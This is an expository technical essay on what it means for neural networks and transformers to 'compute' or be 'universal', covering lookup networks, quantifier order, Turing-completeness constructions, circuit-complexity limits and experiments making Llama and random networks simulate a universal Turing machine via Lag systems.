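The network computes a function f of two bits using four parts, each of which outputs 1 on a different one of the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 and 0 on the other three. It multiplies these outputs by f(00), f(01), f(10) and f(11), respectively, and adds the results. For XOR, the coefficients are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

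The network for ten-bit inputs has 1,024 hidden neurons. Their weights are the same for every function, so only the 1,024 output coefficients vary, and each is 0 or 1. The class covers all Boolean functions of ten bits with 1,024 parameter bits, the minimum that the counting limit allows.

As with Boolean circuits, some network always exists, so the claim that one exists is interesting only if it says how large the network is. Two ten-digit numbers take up 68 bits, so a lookup network for adding them needs 2⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁰, hidden neurons. The smallest hand-set entry in the addition contest has 10 parameters. "A neural network can add ten-digit numbers" would be true even if the lookup network were the only one possible.

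Aaronson uses a lookup table in the same way in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. In a Turing test, a judge decides from a conversation whether the other party is human. Aaronson assumes that no such conversation exceeds 10²⁰ bits. A finite table could then hold a human-like reply to every possible conversation history, although it would be far too big to fit in the observable universe. He concludes that a program that passes the test exists, so anyone who thinks machines can't pass has to argue about the resources they would need.

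Limits on depth and numerical precision can also make a capacity claim informative when the claim covers inputs of every length. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) studies transformers that receive filler tokens, such as "...", after the input. Each filler token gives the network another position at which to compute. The transformers have a constant number of layers, constant precision, a width that grows with the logarithm of the input length and a polynomial number of filler tokens.

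London and Kanade prove that this class computes exactly the functions that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. Such circuits can't compute parity at every length, so these transformers can't either, whatever their parameters. If the precision can grow logarithmically with input length, the class does include parity. The limit doesn't apply to strings of only ten bits, because a lookup table is enough to compute their parity.

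### One network for every length, or a new one for each

If one network implements a function at every input length, then each length has a network that implements it. The converse is false. A counterexample uses a numbering of the Turing machines 1, 2, 3, … and the function f(x) that is 1 if the machine whose number is the length of x halts on an empty tape, and 0 otherwise. All strings of the same length have the same answer, so a step neuron that ignores its input and has bias 0 or −1 implements f at that length. Every length therefore has a one-parameter network, but no program can compute the right bias for every length, because that would solve the halting problem.

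Researchers call a family uniform if one rule generates its networks, though versions of this requirement differ. London and Kanade require a Turing machine that takes the length n and produces all the weights, using memory proportional to log n. A second machine does the same for the vectors that mark token positions. Yang and colleagues allow parameters to depend on a maximum length N but recommend limiting the time it takes to compute them.

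*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) calls a family fully uniform if it uses the same parameters at every length, which is the "∃θ ∀n" row of the table. Another version, between the last two rows, requires a network to be correct at all lengths up to N but allows a different network for each N. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a result of this form. It also notes that if parameters have fixed precision and each absolute position has its own vector, generally no single transformer works at every length, and the width has to grow.

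Allowing new parameters for longer inputs sometimes matches how real models are built. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) points out that the GPT architecture with trainable position vectors needs more parameters to accept longer inputs. London and Kanade give the example of Meta, which doubled the width of its largest model between Llama 2 and Llama 3 and extended the input from 4,096 tokens to 128,000. But developers train such models by a common procedure, whereas a claim that suitable parameters merely exist for each input length allows them to be unrelated from one length to the next.

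A network can also do more computation on longer inputs without new parameters by applying the same block of layers repeatedly, as a looped transformer does. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) contrasts its looped transformer with an earlier construction that needed different weights for each input length. The looped transformer has s initial layers, a block of r layers that runs d(n) times on inputs of length n, and t final layers. Its total depth, s + r × d(n) + t, grows with n, but its weights stay the same.

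Even then, resources other than the number of loops may grow. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), describes a construction that reproduces m steps of written reasoning in m passes through a loop. The construction also uses m extra token positions, a wider internal representation and more attention heads, so Le and colleagues don't credit the result to looping alone.

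### What "computes" can mean

Ordinary wording often doesn't show whether a claim is about one network or a class of networks. For example, *Emergent Models*, by Bocchese and colleagues, says a model "computes" g if some setting θ makes its function Φ_θ equal to g. By this definition, the step neuron h(wx + b) computes all four functions of one bit, including both "copy the bit" and "flip the bit", although in everyday usage a machine that computes one of those two doesn't compute the other.

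In their framework, θ may also include parts of the encoder and decoder, so the requirement that these be simple has to prevent them from computing the function themselves. Their theorem on "latent universality" goes further by fixing the update rule, encoder and decoder, so that only the starting pattern changes between functions. In their arithmetic experiments, however, they trained both the starting pattern and the update rule separately for each task, such as x + 1 or 2x.

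When the outputs are continuous, Bocchese and colleagues count a model as computing a function if, for every tolerance ε > 0, some setting θ_ε keeps every output within ε of the correct one. The setting may depend on ε, so a model can compute a function that none of its settings gives exactly. For example, suppose Φ_θ(x) = x + θ, where θ must be positive. Setting θ = ε/2 keeps every output within ε of x, so the model computes the identity function, even though no permitted setting gives the correct output for any input.

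Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, gives a definition with the same quantifiers but mentions the class explicitly. A language L, meaning a set of inputs, is "expressible within" a class of functions if some function in the class returns 1 on every member of L and 0 on every other input. The definition doesn't require that anyone can compute that function or find it from data. Zhao remarks that expressibility is vacuous if the class contains all functions, because every language, even an undecidable one, then has a correct function in the class.

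The claim that a class of networks can express a finite function can be vacuous even if the class doesn't contain every imaginable function. For example, networks with ten binary inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons can express every set of ten-bit strings, so we learn nothing about a particular set from the fact that they can express it. With fewer hidden neurons, the claim may be informative.

Zhao defines computability with the same pair of quantifiers, "there is a machine such that for every input", but changes the class to Turing machines that always halt. Zhao then states that every computable language is expressible, while the halting problem is expressible but not computable. This comparison uses the class of all functions, so every language is trivially expressible. With a narrower class, a computable function may not be expressible. For example, XOR is computable, but no single neuron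 with a step activation expresses it.

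## What do universality theorems about neural networks assert?

Researchers use the word "universal" for two kinds of theorem about neural networks. One kind concerns approximation. Under a 1989 theorem, any continuous function f on the unit cube can be approximated to within any tolerance ε > 0, at every point of the cube, by a network with a single hidden layer. The encoding and decoding leave the numbers unchanged, and the network's width and weights depend on both f and ε. The theorem adds little for functions with finite domains, because a lookup network already computes them exactly.

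The other kind of theorem concerns computation. A class of networks is Turing complete if it can recognise exactly the sets of strings that Turing machines can. These theorems cover inputs of every length, so they can't be proved by constructing a finite lookup table. Most have the form "for every machine there are parameters θ that work for every input x". They differ in the precision they assume and in whether the program is encoded in the weights, the input or the prompt.

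### Replacing gates with neurons

If the input length is fixed, we can write a procedure as a circuit and copy the circuit into a network. For bits x and y, one ReLU neuron is enough for each of these gates:

NOT x = ReLU(1 − x)

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x NOR y = ReLU(1 − x − y)

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) combines them into a half adder, which adds two bits and returns a sum bit and a carry bit. Layer 1 computes AND and NOR. Layer 2 negates both, which gives NAND and OR. Layer 3 takes the AND of these to get the sum bit and negates NAND to get the carry bit. For 1 + 1, the layers output (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), so the sum bit is 0 and the carry bit is 1, which is binary 10, or two.

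Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, turn this idea into a general method. They keep a circuit's wiring and replace each gate with a small ReLU network from a list. The list covers logic, fixed-length binary arithmetic and operations such as the maximum. Computing the maximum of n numbers takes about log₂ n layers of width 3n. The replacements are exact on the numbers a digital computer can store, so errors don't build up from gate to gate.

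The size of the network therefore grows with the size of the circuit. For example, about k³ additions and minimum operations can find the shortest distances between all pairs of k points on a road map, so a single ReLU network with a number of parameters proportional to k³ can compute these distances for any road lengths. A network that simulates T steps of a Turing machine has a size roughly quadratic in T, so longer runs need larger networks.

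A second theorem in the same paper covers every function on a finite grid of numbers. It uses a lookup network like the one described earlier, whose fixed part, the "universal encoder", has one output for each grid point. A sign, four binary digits before the point and three after it can represent 255 numbers, so the encoder needs 65,025 outputs for a function of two such numbers. If we counted the universal encoder as part of E, the network would only have to compute a weighted sum.

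Kratsios and colleagues conclude that "no reasoning task lies beyond the reach of neural networks". For finite functions, this already follows from the fact that a network can implement a lookup table, but the gate-by-gate theorem also gives the size of the network.

### Storing a stack in one number

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a state from a finite list. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The machine can use any amount of tape, so a network with finitely many parameters can match it only if something else grows, such as the number of digits in its internal values or the list of tokens it has written.

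Bates gives the example of a machine that checks whether parentheses balance. B and E mark the beginning and end of the tape. In state R, the machine moves right to the nearest closing parenthesis and crosses it out. In state M, it moves left to the nearest opening one and crosses that out too. When it reaches E, it goes back in state V to check that every parenthesis has been crossed out. The table shows its run on B()E, with x for a crossed-out symbol.

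| Time | Cell | State | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | I | B | B | right |
| 1 | 1 | R | ( | ( | right |
| 2 | 2 | R | ) | x | left |
| 3 | 1 | M | ( | x | right |
| 4 | 2 | R | x | x | right |
| 5 | 3 | R | E | E | left |
| 6 | 2 | V | x | x | left |
| 7 | 1 | V | x | x | left |
| 8 | 0 | V | B | B | right |

The machine then halts and accepts the string.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1992 (journal version 1995) that recurrent networks, which feed their own internal values back in at each step, can simulate any Turing machine. Their network stores the machine's tape in two stacks, lists where only the top item is accessible. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the head, and the other holds the rest. To move the head right, the network removes ("pops") the top symbol of the right-hand stack and adds ("pushes") a symbol onto the left-hand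 one.

Each stack is a single number v between 0 and 1. In base 4, its digits are 1 for each bit 0 and 3 for each bit 1, with the top of the stack first. Let σ(z) be z clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The stack operations are then

push(v, a) = (v + 2a + 1)/4

top(v) = σ(4v − 2)

pop(v) = 4v − 2 top(v) − 1.

Here is an example that starts with 1 on top of 0.

| Operation | Calculation | Stack afterwards, top first |
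|---|---|---|
| Start | v = 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16 | 10 |
| Push 0 | (13/16 + 1)/4 = 29/64 | 010 |
| Read top | σ(29/16 − 2) = 0 | 010 |
| Pop | 29/16 − 0 − 1 = 13/16 | 10 |
| Read top | σ(13/4 − 2) = 1 | 10 |
| Pop | 13/4 − 2 − 1 = 1/4 | 0 |

The empty stack has the value 0, and σ(4v) distinguishes it from all others.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm explain in *A Universal Uniform Approximation Theorem for Neural Networks* why ordinary binary digits wouldn't work. The first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at v = 1/2, and a ReLU network is continuous, so it can't reproduce the jump. With the digits 1 and 3, stacks with 0 on top have values from 1/4 to 1/2, and stacks with 1 on top have values from 3/4 to 1. The network's behaviour between 1/2 and 3/4 doesn't matter, because no stack has a value there. The possible stack values form a Cantor set, which has gaps at every scale.

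*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) sketches the rest of the proof. For a stack machine with m states, 10m + 30 neurons are enough. The encoder feeds in one bit at a time and then an end signal, and the network builds the stack code itself. The decoder checks whether one particular neuron is 1. Neither map does significant computation, and the program is in the weights, which are rational numbers. With arbitrary real weights, such networks could compute more than any Turing machine, because the digits of one weight can hold an infinite table.

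The main drawback is the precision required. Each symbol on a stack takes two binary digits, so a stack of 1,000 symbols needs a number with about 2,000 digits. If each of k neurons holds only p bits, the network has at most 2^(kp) internal states and is therefore a finite automaton. Wei, Chen and Ma (2021), in *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, cite this as an example of how infinite precision can make an architecture look more powerful than it is.

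The same problem occurs in practice in Bates's software package, which sets all of a network's weights from a machine's rules, without training. A version with four layers per machine step uses base 4 and is stable on typical inputs. A single-layer version uses base 40, so every pop multiplies the rounding error by 40. Even with 64-bit numbers, it becomes unreliable after about eight pops, enough for only four matched pairs of parentheses.

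### Reconstructing the tape from a history

A transformer can keep a history of the machine's steps instead of packing the tape into one number. It retrieves information from that history with attention, which gives every earlier position a score and returns a weighted average of the vectors there. Practical models use softmax, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. Many proofs instead use hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, or splits it equally among tied positions.

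In the 2019 construction by Pérez and colleagues, each vector in the history records one step's state and the symbol under the head. Three decoder layers produce the next vector:

1. A small network applies the machine's rules to get the next state, the symbol to write and the move.
2. Attention combines all the moves so far to find the head's next cell.
3. Attention finds the last time the head was at that cell and copies the symbol written then.

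In the example run, the moves before time 4 are right, right, left and right, which add up to 2, so the head is at cell 2. It was last there at time 2, when the machine wrote x, so it now reads x. If the head has never been at a cell before, the symbol comes from the input or is blank.

Equal attention to the four moves gives their average, 2/4, instead of their sum. These fractions get finer as the run gets longer, so the required precision grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is still far less than Siegelmann and Sontag's network needs.

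Pérez and colleagues also argue that their type of transformer isn't Turing complete at fixed precision. Without information about position, it gives the same output for aabb and aaabbb, because attention depends only on the proportions of the symbols. It therefore can't compute whether the number of a's is even. Fixed precision allows only finitely many position vectors, so adding them has the same effect as using a larger alphabet.

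Their definition also restricts E and D. A Turing machine must be able to compute the symbol vectors, the position vectors and the test for a final output in linear time. They added the limits on the symbol vectors and the final test explicitly to prevent "cheating", in which the encoding or the stopping rule does the computation.

Wei, Chen and Ma reduced the required precision further in 2021 by writing positions in binary, with a separate coordinate for each bit. Their network simulates a machine for at most T steps and needs about log log T bits of precision. A chain of adders updates the head's position. The network then finds the last visit to a cell by binary search, with one attention layer for each bit of the step number.

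For example, at time 6 the head is at cell 2, which it visited earlier at times 2 and 4 (010 and 100 in binary). The search first checks for an earlier visit whose time starts with 1 and finds one. It then checks for a time starting with 11 and finds none, so the second bit is 0. Finally, it checks for 101 and finds none, so the last bit is also 0 and the result is 100, which is time 4.

Bates's package also includes this transformer. For the parentheses machine and T = 100, its vectors have 59 coordinates, and it uses seven adders and nine attention layers over the history. Instead of hard attention, it multiplies the scores by 9,999 and applies softmax. Wrong matches score at least one point lower than the correct one before the multiplication, so their softmax weights are too small for a 32-bit number and become exactly 0. According to Bates, the simulation is exact in 32-bit arithmetic.

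The quantifiers are weaker than in the earlier theorems, because the network must grow with T. The loop also passes whole vectors from one step to the next, whereas a language model's loop passes only tokens.

### Softmax, rounding and ordinary tokens

The transformer in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) matches real models in several of these respects. It writes tokens from a fixed vocabulary, uses softmax and rounds its numbers. Before its answer, it writes intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought. These include one token for each step of the machine and, at regular intervals, the position of each of the machine's heads in binary.

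Replacing hard attention with softmax introduces an error of at most 2n e^(−β), where n is the number of positions and β is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. With a million positions and β = 20, the error is at most about 0.004. In earlier constructions, the gap shrinks as the text gets longer. If the gap were one millionth, the scores would have to be multiplied by 20 million to reach the same bound.

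Brösamle and Eckstein avoid this by using only −1, 0 and 1 as internal values, which keeps the scores well apart. After each attention layer, another small network moves any value within 1/4 of −1, 0 or 1 back to that number. The same kind of correction made the chain of inexact XOR networks reliable. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also compiled random Turing machines into such transformers and checked the results.

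The drawback is that depth and width grow with the logarithm of the permitted number of steps. If the transformer may periodically write a summary of the tape and continue from that summary alone, they grow instead with the logarithm of the amount of tape used. The only Turing-complete softmax transformer of fixed size that Brösamle and Eckstein know of is a 2026 construction by Jiang and colleagues. It can take exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates, and it needs precision that grows linearly with that machine's running time.

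### Using the context window as a queue

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) keeps the number of parameters and their precision constant. Its transformers simulate a Post machine, which has a finite set of states and a queue. At each step, the machine reads the symbol at the front of the queue and adds one at the back. A Post machine is as powerful as a Turing machine because the queue can hold the tape and rotate it until the right cell reaches the front.

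A context window of s tokens works the same way. Each token holds a symbol and a state. One attention head fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window, the newest token supplies the state, and a small network applies the machine's rules to produce the next token. The oldest token then drops out.

Parity is a simple example. Suppose the input is 101, the window has four tokens and # marks the end. The first four tokens are 1, 0, 1 and #, all with the state "even". The transformer reads 1 and writes 1 with "odd", reads 0 and writes 0 with "odd", then reads 1 and writes 1 with "even". The next symbol is #, so the answer is "even".

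Li and Wang prove that, for s(n) ≥ n, fixed-size transformers with a window proportional to s(n) solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that Turing machines solve with tape proportional to s(n). It is simpler to show that a Turing machine can simulate such a transformer than the reverse, because the machine can store the current window on its tape and recompute each token.

The position vectors aren't completely fixed, however. They mark the newest token with 1, the oldest with 2 and all others with 0, so the 2 has to move when the window grows. The same parameters work for every length, but someone has to know how much tape the machine will need and place the 2 accordingly. The simulation is also slow, and may need on the order of a billion tokens for a machine that runs for a million steps on 1,000 cells. Brösamle and Eckstein report that Li and Wang reduced this slowdown in 2026, but that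 the position vectors still depend on the space bound.

### Putting the program in the input

In most of these constructions, running a new program requires new weights. A universal Turing machine reads a description of another machine and simulates it. Li and Wang point out that a transformer that simulates a universal machine can therefore take any program in its prompt, without new weights. Qiu and colleagues had already built a fixed transformer of this kind in 2024, with precision that grows with the input length.

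Bournez and colleagues do the same for approximation. For each dimension d, they build one ReLU network of width at most 12 that takes a point x, a number describing a function f, and a tolerance ε. After enough repetitions, its first d outputs are within ε of f(x). In the classical theorem, by contrast, the network depends on f and ε.

The input x is not encoded, so the network has to convert it from an ordinary real number into the base-4 code with digits 1 and 3. No continuous function can do this for every x, because the digits jump as x varies. The network therefore converts both x and a slightly shifted copy, and at least one conversion is always correct. Each conversion has an error signal, which is 0 if the conversion is correct. If the signal is positive, the network keeps doubling it and subtracts it from that copy's result, which eventually becomes negative. The larger of the two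 results is then correct.

The theorem states that one number of repetitions T works for every x. But according to the proof, the error signal can start out arbitrarily small, so the number of doublings has no bound. For general real inputs, this argument therefore seems to let T depend on x. For inputs with p binary digits, the paper gives a bound polynomial in p and the length of f's description.

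For an arbitrary continuous function, the description can be an infinite string encoded in the digits of one real number, and for some functions no program could produce that string.

The table compares the theorems. T is a bound on the number of steps or repetitions, and π is a prompt.

| Theorem | Encoding E | Decoding D | Order of quantifiers | Precision | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical approximation, 1989 | None | None, error up to ε | ∀f, ε ∃θ ∀x | Exact real numbers | Weights |
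| Siegelmann and Sontag, 1992 | One bit at a time, then an end signal | Check one neuron | ∀machine ∃θ ∀x | Grows with the tape used | Weights |
| Pérez and colleagues, 2019 | Symbol vector plus position vector | Linear-time test of the last vector | ∀machine ∃θ ∀x | Grows with log of the steps | Weights |
| Wei and colleagues, 2021 | Symbol vector plus binary position | Accept or reject | ∀machine, T ∃θ ∀x | About log log T bits | Weights |
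| Qiu and colleagues, 2024 | Tokens, in linear time | Tokens, in linear time | ∃θ ∀f ∃π ∀x | Grows with input length | Prompt |
| Li and Wang, 2025 | One token per bit | Read the final answer | ∀machine ∃θ ∀x, with position marks set by the window | Constant | Weights or prompt |
| Bournez and colleagues, 2025 | None for x | First d outputs, error up to ε | ∃θ ∀f, ε ∃T ∀x | Exact real numbers | Input |
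| Kratsios and colleagues, 2025 | Numbers on a finite grid | None | ∀circuit ∃θ ∀x | Slightly more than the data | Weights and wiring |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026 | Tokens between markers | Tokens between markers | ∀machine, T ∃θ ∀x | At most about log log T bits | Weights |

Bates lists the precision of Wei, Chen and Ma's transformer as constant, but their own paper gives log log T.

The position vectors can also contain the program. Brösamle and Eckstein point out that *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* stores a whole circuit in them, one piece per position. The number of parameters therefore grows faster than the length of the text.

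### What transformers of fixed depth can't compute

All the transformers in the table that simulate Turing machines run in a loop. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no intermediate tokens is much weaker, because each layer computes sums, comparisons and averages over all positions at once, which shallow circuits can also do.

The type of circuit depends on the precision. If the precision is constant, circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with constant depth and polynomial size are enough. These circuits define the class AC⁰. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the circuits also need majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. Adding them gives the larger class TC⁰.

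Intermediate tokens lift these limits because each token becomes part of the next input. A transformer with 10 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 10,000 layers of computation in sequence. Li and Wang cite earlier results showing that polynomially many intermediate tokens are enough to solve every problem in P.

Extra depth also extends what a transformer can compute. A transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can combine neighbouring results in pairs, so three rounds are enough for the parity of eight bits. Such transformers can recognise every language that a finite automaton can, without intermediate tokens.

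Some of the resulting separations are proved, and others depend on open conjectures:

- **Constant precision:** As we have seen, transformers of fixed depth can't compute parity at every length without intermediate tokens. With them, the queue construction can. This separation is unconditional.
- **Logarithmic precision, polynomially many tokens:** Intermediate tokens add new problems here only if TC⁰ differs from P, which is a conjecture.
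- **Logarithmic precision, unlimited tokens:** With a window of polynomial length, Li and Wang's transformers solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory. Some of these problems are provably outside TC⁰, provided that one simple rule generates the circuits for all lengths. This separation is therefore unconditional for uniform families.
- **Logarithmically many tokens:** Qiu and colleagues show that these aren't enough for the hardest problems in NL, such as finding out whether a directed graph has a path between two points, if L ≠ NL. L is the class of problems that a program can solve with logarithmic memory, and NL also allows the program to guess.

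We know of no proof that TC⁰ differs from P or that L differs from NL.

Li and Wang's theorem also implies unconditionally that fixed-size transformers with windows proportional to n² can solve problems that those with windows proportional to n can't. This follows because the same is true of Turing machines with tapes of those lengths.

All these limits depend on a weak encoder. Suppose E gives the transformer each bit together with the parity of all the bits so far. For 1101, it sends (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). This encoding is injective, uses one vector per bit and needs only one bit of memory to compute. But the last vector already contains the parity of the whole string, so a transformer of fixed depth and constant precision only has to copy it. An encoder that writes a complete chain of thought into the prompt would remove the limit for any function the encoder can compute. The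 circuit limits don't apply to either encoding because they assume that each symbol's vector depends only on that symbol and its position.

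## Has any particular language model been shown to implement a universal computer?

Yes, Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct has, if the network map M includes a loop that feeds the model's output back to it and the loop has unlimited memory. Lewandowski and colleagues proved this in January 2026. Meta has published the model's parameters, which come from ordinary training, whereas the universality theorems above are about networks whose parameters somebody chose for the proof. Lewandowski and colleagues also report a similar result for networks with random parameters, and they conclude that training doesn't give language models their computational power. Whether that follows depends on how much of the computation the encoding performs.

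No language model has been shown to implement a universal computer without a loop. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic language model that reads only strings of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton. Schuurmans therefore attached a read-write memory to a Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and the combined system simulated U₁₅,₂, a universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 tape symbols. But an outside program had to parse the model's output to manage the memory. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) regard this as a weakness in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, because the parser does part of the computation. They use a simpler loop based on a Lag system, an abstract machine from 1963.

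### Lag systems

A Lag system consists of a string of symbols and a finite list of rules, each pairing a short pattern with an output. At each step, the system finds the rule whose pattern matches the start of the string, appends that rule's output to the end, and deletes the first symbol. For example, if every pair xy has the rule xy → x, the string works as a rotating queue, so abcd becomes bcda, then cdab, and so on.

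A language model with a fixed context window also maps a short string to an output, so it can replace the rules. Ordinary decoding reads the most recent tokens, so the beginning of a long text drops out of the window. Schuurmans and colleagues instead start the window at the front of the string, move it forward by one symbol per step, and append the output to the end of the string.

If the model appends exactly one symbol per step, the unread part of the string never gets longer. The system can then simulate only linear bounded automata, which are Turing machines that never leave the part of the tape holding their input. "Extended autoregressive decoding" also lets the model append two symbols in one step, with a halt token to mark the end of each response. The unread part can then grow, which is enough to simulate any Turing machine.

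### Compiling a Turing machine into rules

Schuurmans and colleagues give a procedure that turns any Turing machine into a Lag system whose patterns are two symbols long. Each symbol of the Lag system records the content of one tape cell, the machine's state if the head is on that cell, and sometimes a signal for neighbouring cells. The symbol # marks the end of the tape.

When U₁₅,₂ is in state J and reads 0, it writes 1, moves left and enters state K. The procedure turns this into three kinds of rule, where y is the content of any neighbouring cell:

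0J y → 1K←

y 1K← → yK

1K← y → 1

The first writes the 1 and attaches the new state and a signal, ←. The second moves the state to the cell on the left, and the third removes the signal. General rules copy all other symbols unchanged. Here is the complete move on the tape 101, with the head on the middle cell.

| Step | Reads | Appends | String afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 1 0J 1 # |
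| 1 | 1 0J | 1 | 0J 1 # 1 |
| 2 | 0J 1 | 1K← | 1 # 1 1K← |
| 3 | 1 # | 1 | # 1 1K← 1 |
| 4 | # 1 | # | 1 1K← 1 # |
| 5 | 1 1K← | 1K | 1K← 1 # 1K |
| 6 | 1K← 1 | 1 | 1 # 1K 1 |
| 7 | 1 # | 1 | # 1K 1 1 |
| 8 | # 1K | # | 1K 1 1 # |

The tape now holds 111, and the machine is in state K with its head on the first cell. Each move left takes 2n steps, where n is the length of the string.

Moving the head right is much slower. Each rule reads a symbol and its right-hand neighbour but replaces only the first, so information can travel only to the left. To reach the next cell on the right, it has to go all the way round the queue and stop in the correct place. One marker stays at the old head position while a fast signal circles the queue, and a second marker moves one cell to the left each time the signal completes a circuit. When the second marker arrives just to the right of the first, a final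 signal makes that cell the new head position. This takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, which is 48 for a string of four symbols.

If the head moves onto #, another rule replaces # with a blank cell followed by a new #. Only rules of this kind append two symbols.

The 2024 Lag system for U₁₅,₂ has 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. Lewandowski and colleagues use a smaller one with 1,857 rules and 249 symbols, and 14 of its rules append two symbols.

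### From 1,857 checks to every input

Their theorem uses a codebook, in which E gives each symbol of the Lag system its own code and D reverses E. There may also be a system prompt S, a fixed text placed before every query. Suppose that for every rule s₁s₂ → t, the model satisfies

M(S E(s₁) E(s₂)) = E(t) E(h),

where h is the halt symbol, and that it likewise returns both codes and then E(h) for each rule with two outputs. Then the model and the loop simulate the Lag system exactly on every starting string.

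The proof is by induction. If the string is correctly encoded before a step, the window contains the codes of its first two symbols. The model returns the code of the correct output, and the loop removes E(h), appends the rest and moves on by one symbol. The string is therefore still correctly encoded after the step.

So a claim about infinitely many inputs reduces to a claim that M implements one finite function with 1,857 inputs. Unlike ten-digit addition, this function is small enough to check on every input. The outputs must match the codes exactly, so errors can't build up from step to step.

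Running another machine T on U₁₅,₂ also means encoding T's rules and input on the tape. Schuurmans and colleagues require only that this encoding be computable. An encoding that ran T and wrote down the answer would meet that requirement. The claim therefore relies on the encoding Turlough Neary and Damien Woods designed for U₁₅,₂, which translates T and its input without running T.

### The experiment with Llama

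For Llama, E gives each symbol its own pair of tokens, and the system prompt contains all the rules written in this code. Each query adds the four tokens that encode the two symbols at the front of the string. For a rule such as 0J 1 → 1K←, the model must reply with the two tokens for 1K← and then the code for halt.

Lewandowski and colleagues found the prompt by automated trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. They set the temperature to zero, so that the model always chose its highest-scoring token, and fixed all random seeds. With the final prompt, the model got all 1,857 rules right. Schuurmans and colleagues had done the same for the 2,027 rules with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A later version of Gemini passed the check on 1,857 rules, but Google has since deprecated it, so outsiders can't verify that result. The 2026 paper therefore uses a model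 with published parameters.

The model has to find a pair of symbols in a list and copy the entry next to it. The list contains only single steps, not the results of whole computations, so the prompt doesn't solve any problem in advance. However, a few lines of ordinary code could search the same list. Schuurmans and colleagues also prove that extended decoding lets a 4-gram model, a table that predicts each symbol from the previous three, simulate any Turing machine. The loop and the rules are therefore enough for a universal computer, and the experiment shows that Llama can reliably do the lookup.

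### The experiment with untrained networks

In the second experiment, a vector encodes each symbol. The network receives only the vectors for the two symbols at the front of the string, with no system prompt. The loop rounds the network's output to the nearest vector in the codebook.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested three architectures: an attention network with eight heads, a recurrent network, and a "meta network" that updates a small linear network as it reads its input. They froze the parameters of all three at their random initial values, then trained two other networks, an encoder and a decoder, until the codebook made the frozen network follow every rule. Each training step used all 1,857 rules.

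They tried 30 random initialisations, with up to 20,000 training steps per run. The fastest runs succeeded after about 1,000 steps. At width 64, where each code is a list of 64 numbers, every run succeeded with all three architectures. Some architectures also succeeded at smaller widths.

Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training "does not give rise to computational expressiveness" but improves programmability, meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. Schuurmans and colleagues had ended their 2024 paper with a similar conjecture, that a randomly initialised language model is almost certainly a universal computer already and that training only makes its behaviour understandable to people.

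### What the codebook could contain

Only the codebook was fitted to the rules. The frozen parameters and the loop were chosen without reference to them. The codebook might store the rules for the network to retrieve, or it might relabel the symbols so that something the random network already computes matches the rules.

The codebook meets several of the limits on encodings discussed earlier. It encodes one symbol at a time, uses the same code for inputs and outputs, and stays the same for strings of every length. Because each symbol is encoded separately, its code can't contain the answer for the particular pair in the window. But it could contain a list of answers, one for each symbol that may come next, and the network would then only have to select one.

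The codebook seems large enough for this. Including the halt symbol, it has 250 codes of 64 numbers each, or 16,000 real numbers. The 1,857 rules have 1,871 output symbols in total, and choosing one of 249 symbols takes just under 8 bits, so the whole table of outputs needs at most about 15,000 bits, or less than one bit per number. It probably needs far fewer, because the rules follow regular patterns. U₁₅,₂ itself has only 30 combinations of state and symbol, and six bits are enough to describe what it does in each.

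It is less clear how many bits a random network can retrieve from its codes. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, also froze transformers at random parameters and trained only the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. They tested whether a network of width 128 could memorise a table that assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each pair of numbers in that range. The network learned about 5% of the table, or 0.41 bits per trained parameter. At that rate, 16,000 trained parameters would hold about 6,600 bits, less than half of what the rule table would need if it had no pattern.

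A fully trained transformer of the same size stored 2.88 bits per parameter, and *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites estimates of about 2 and 3.6 for trained transformers. These rates come from different tasks and much larger networks, so they are only a rough guide to the codebook's capacity. The capacity estimate shows that the codebook could store the program, but not that it does.

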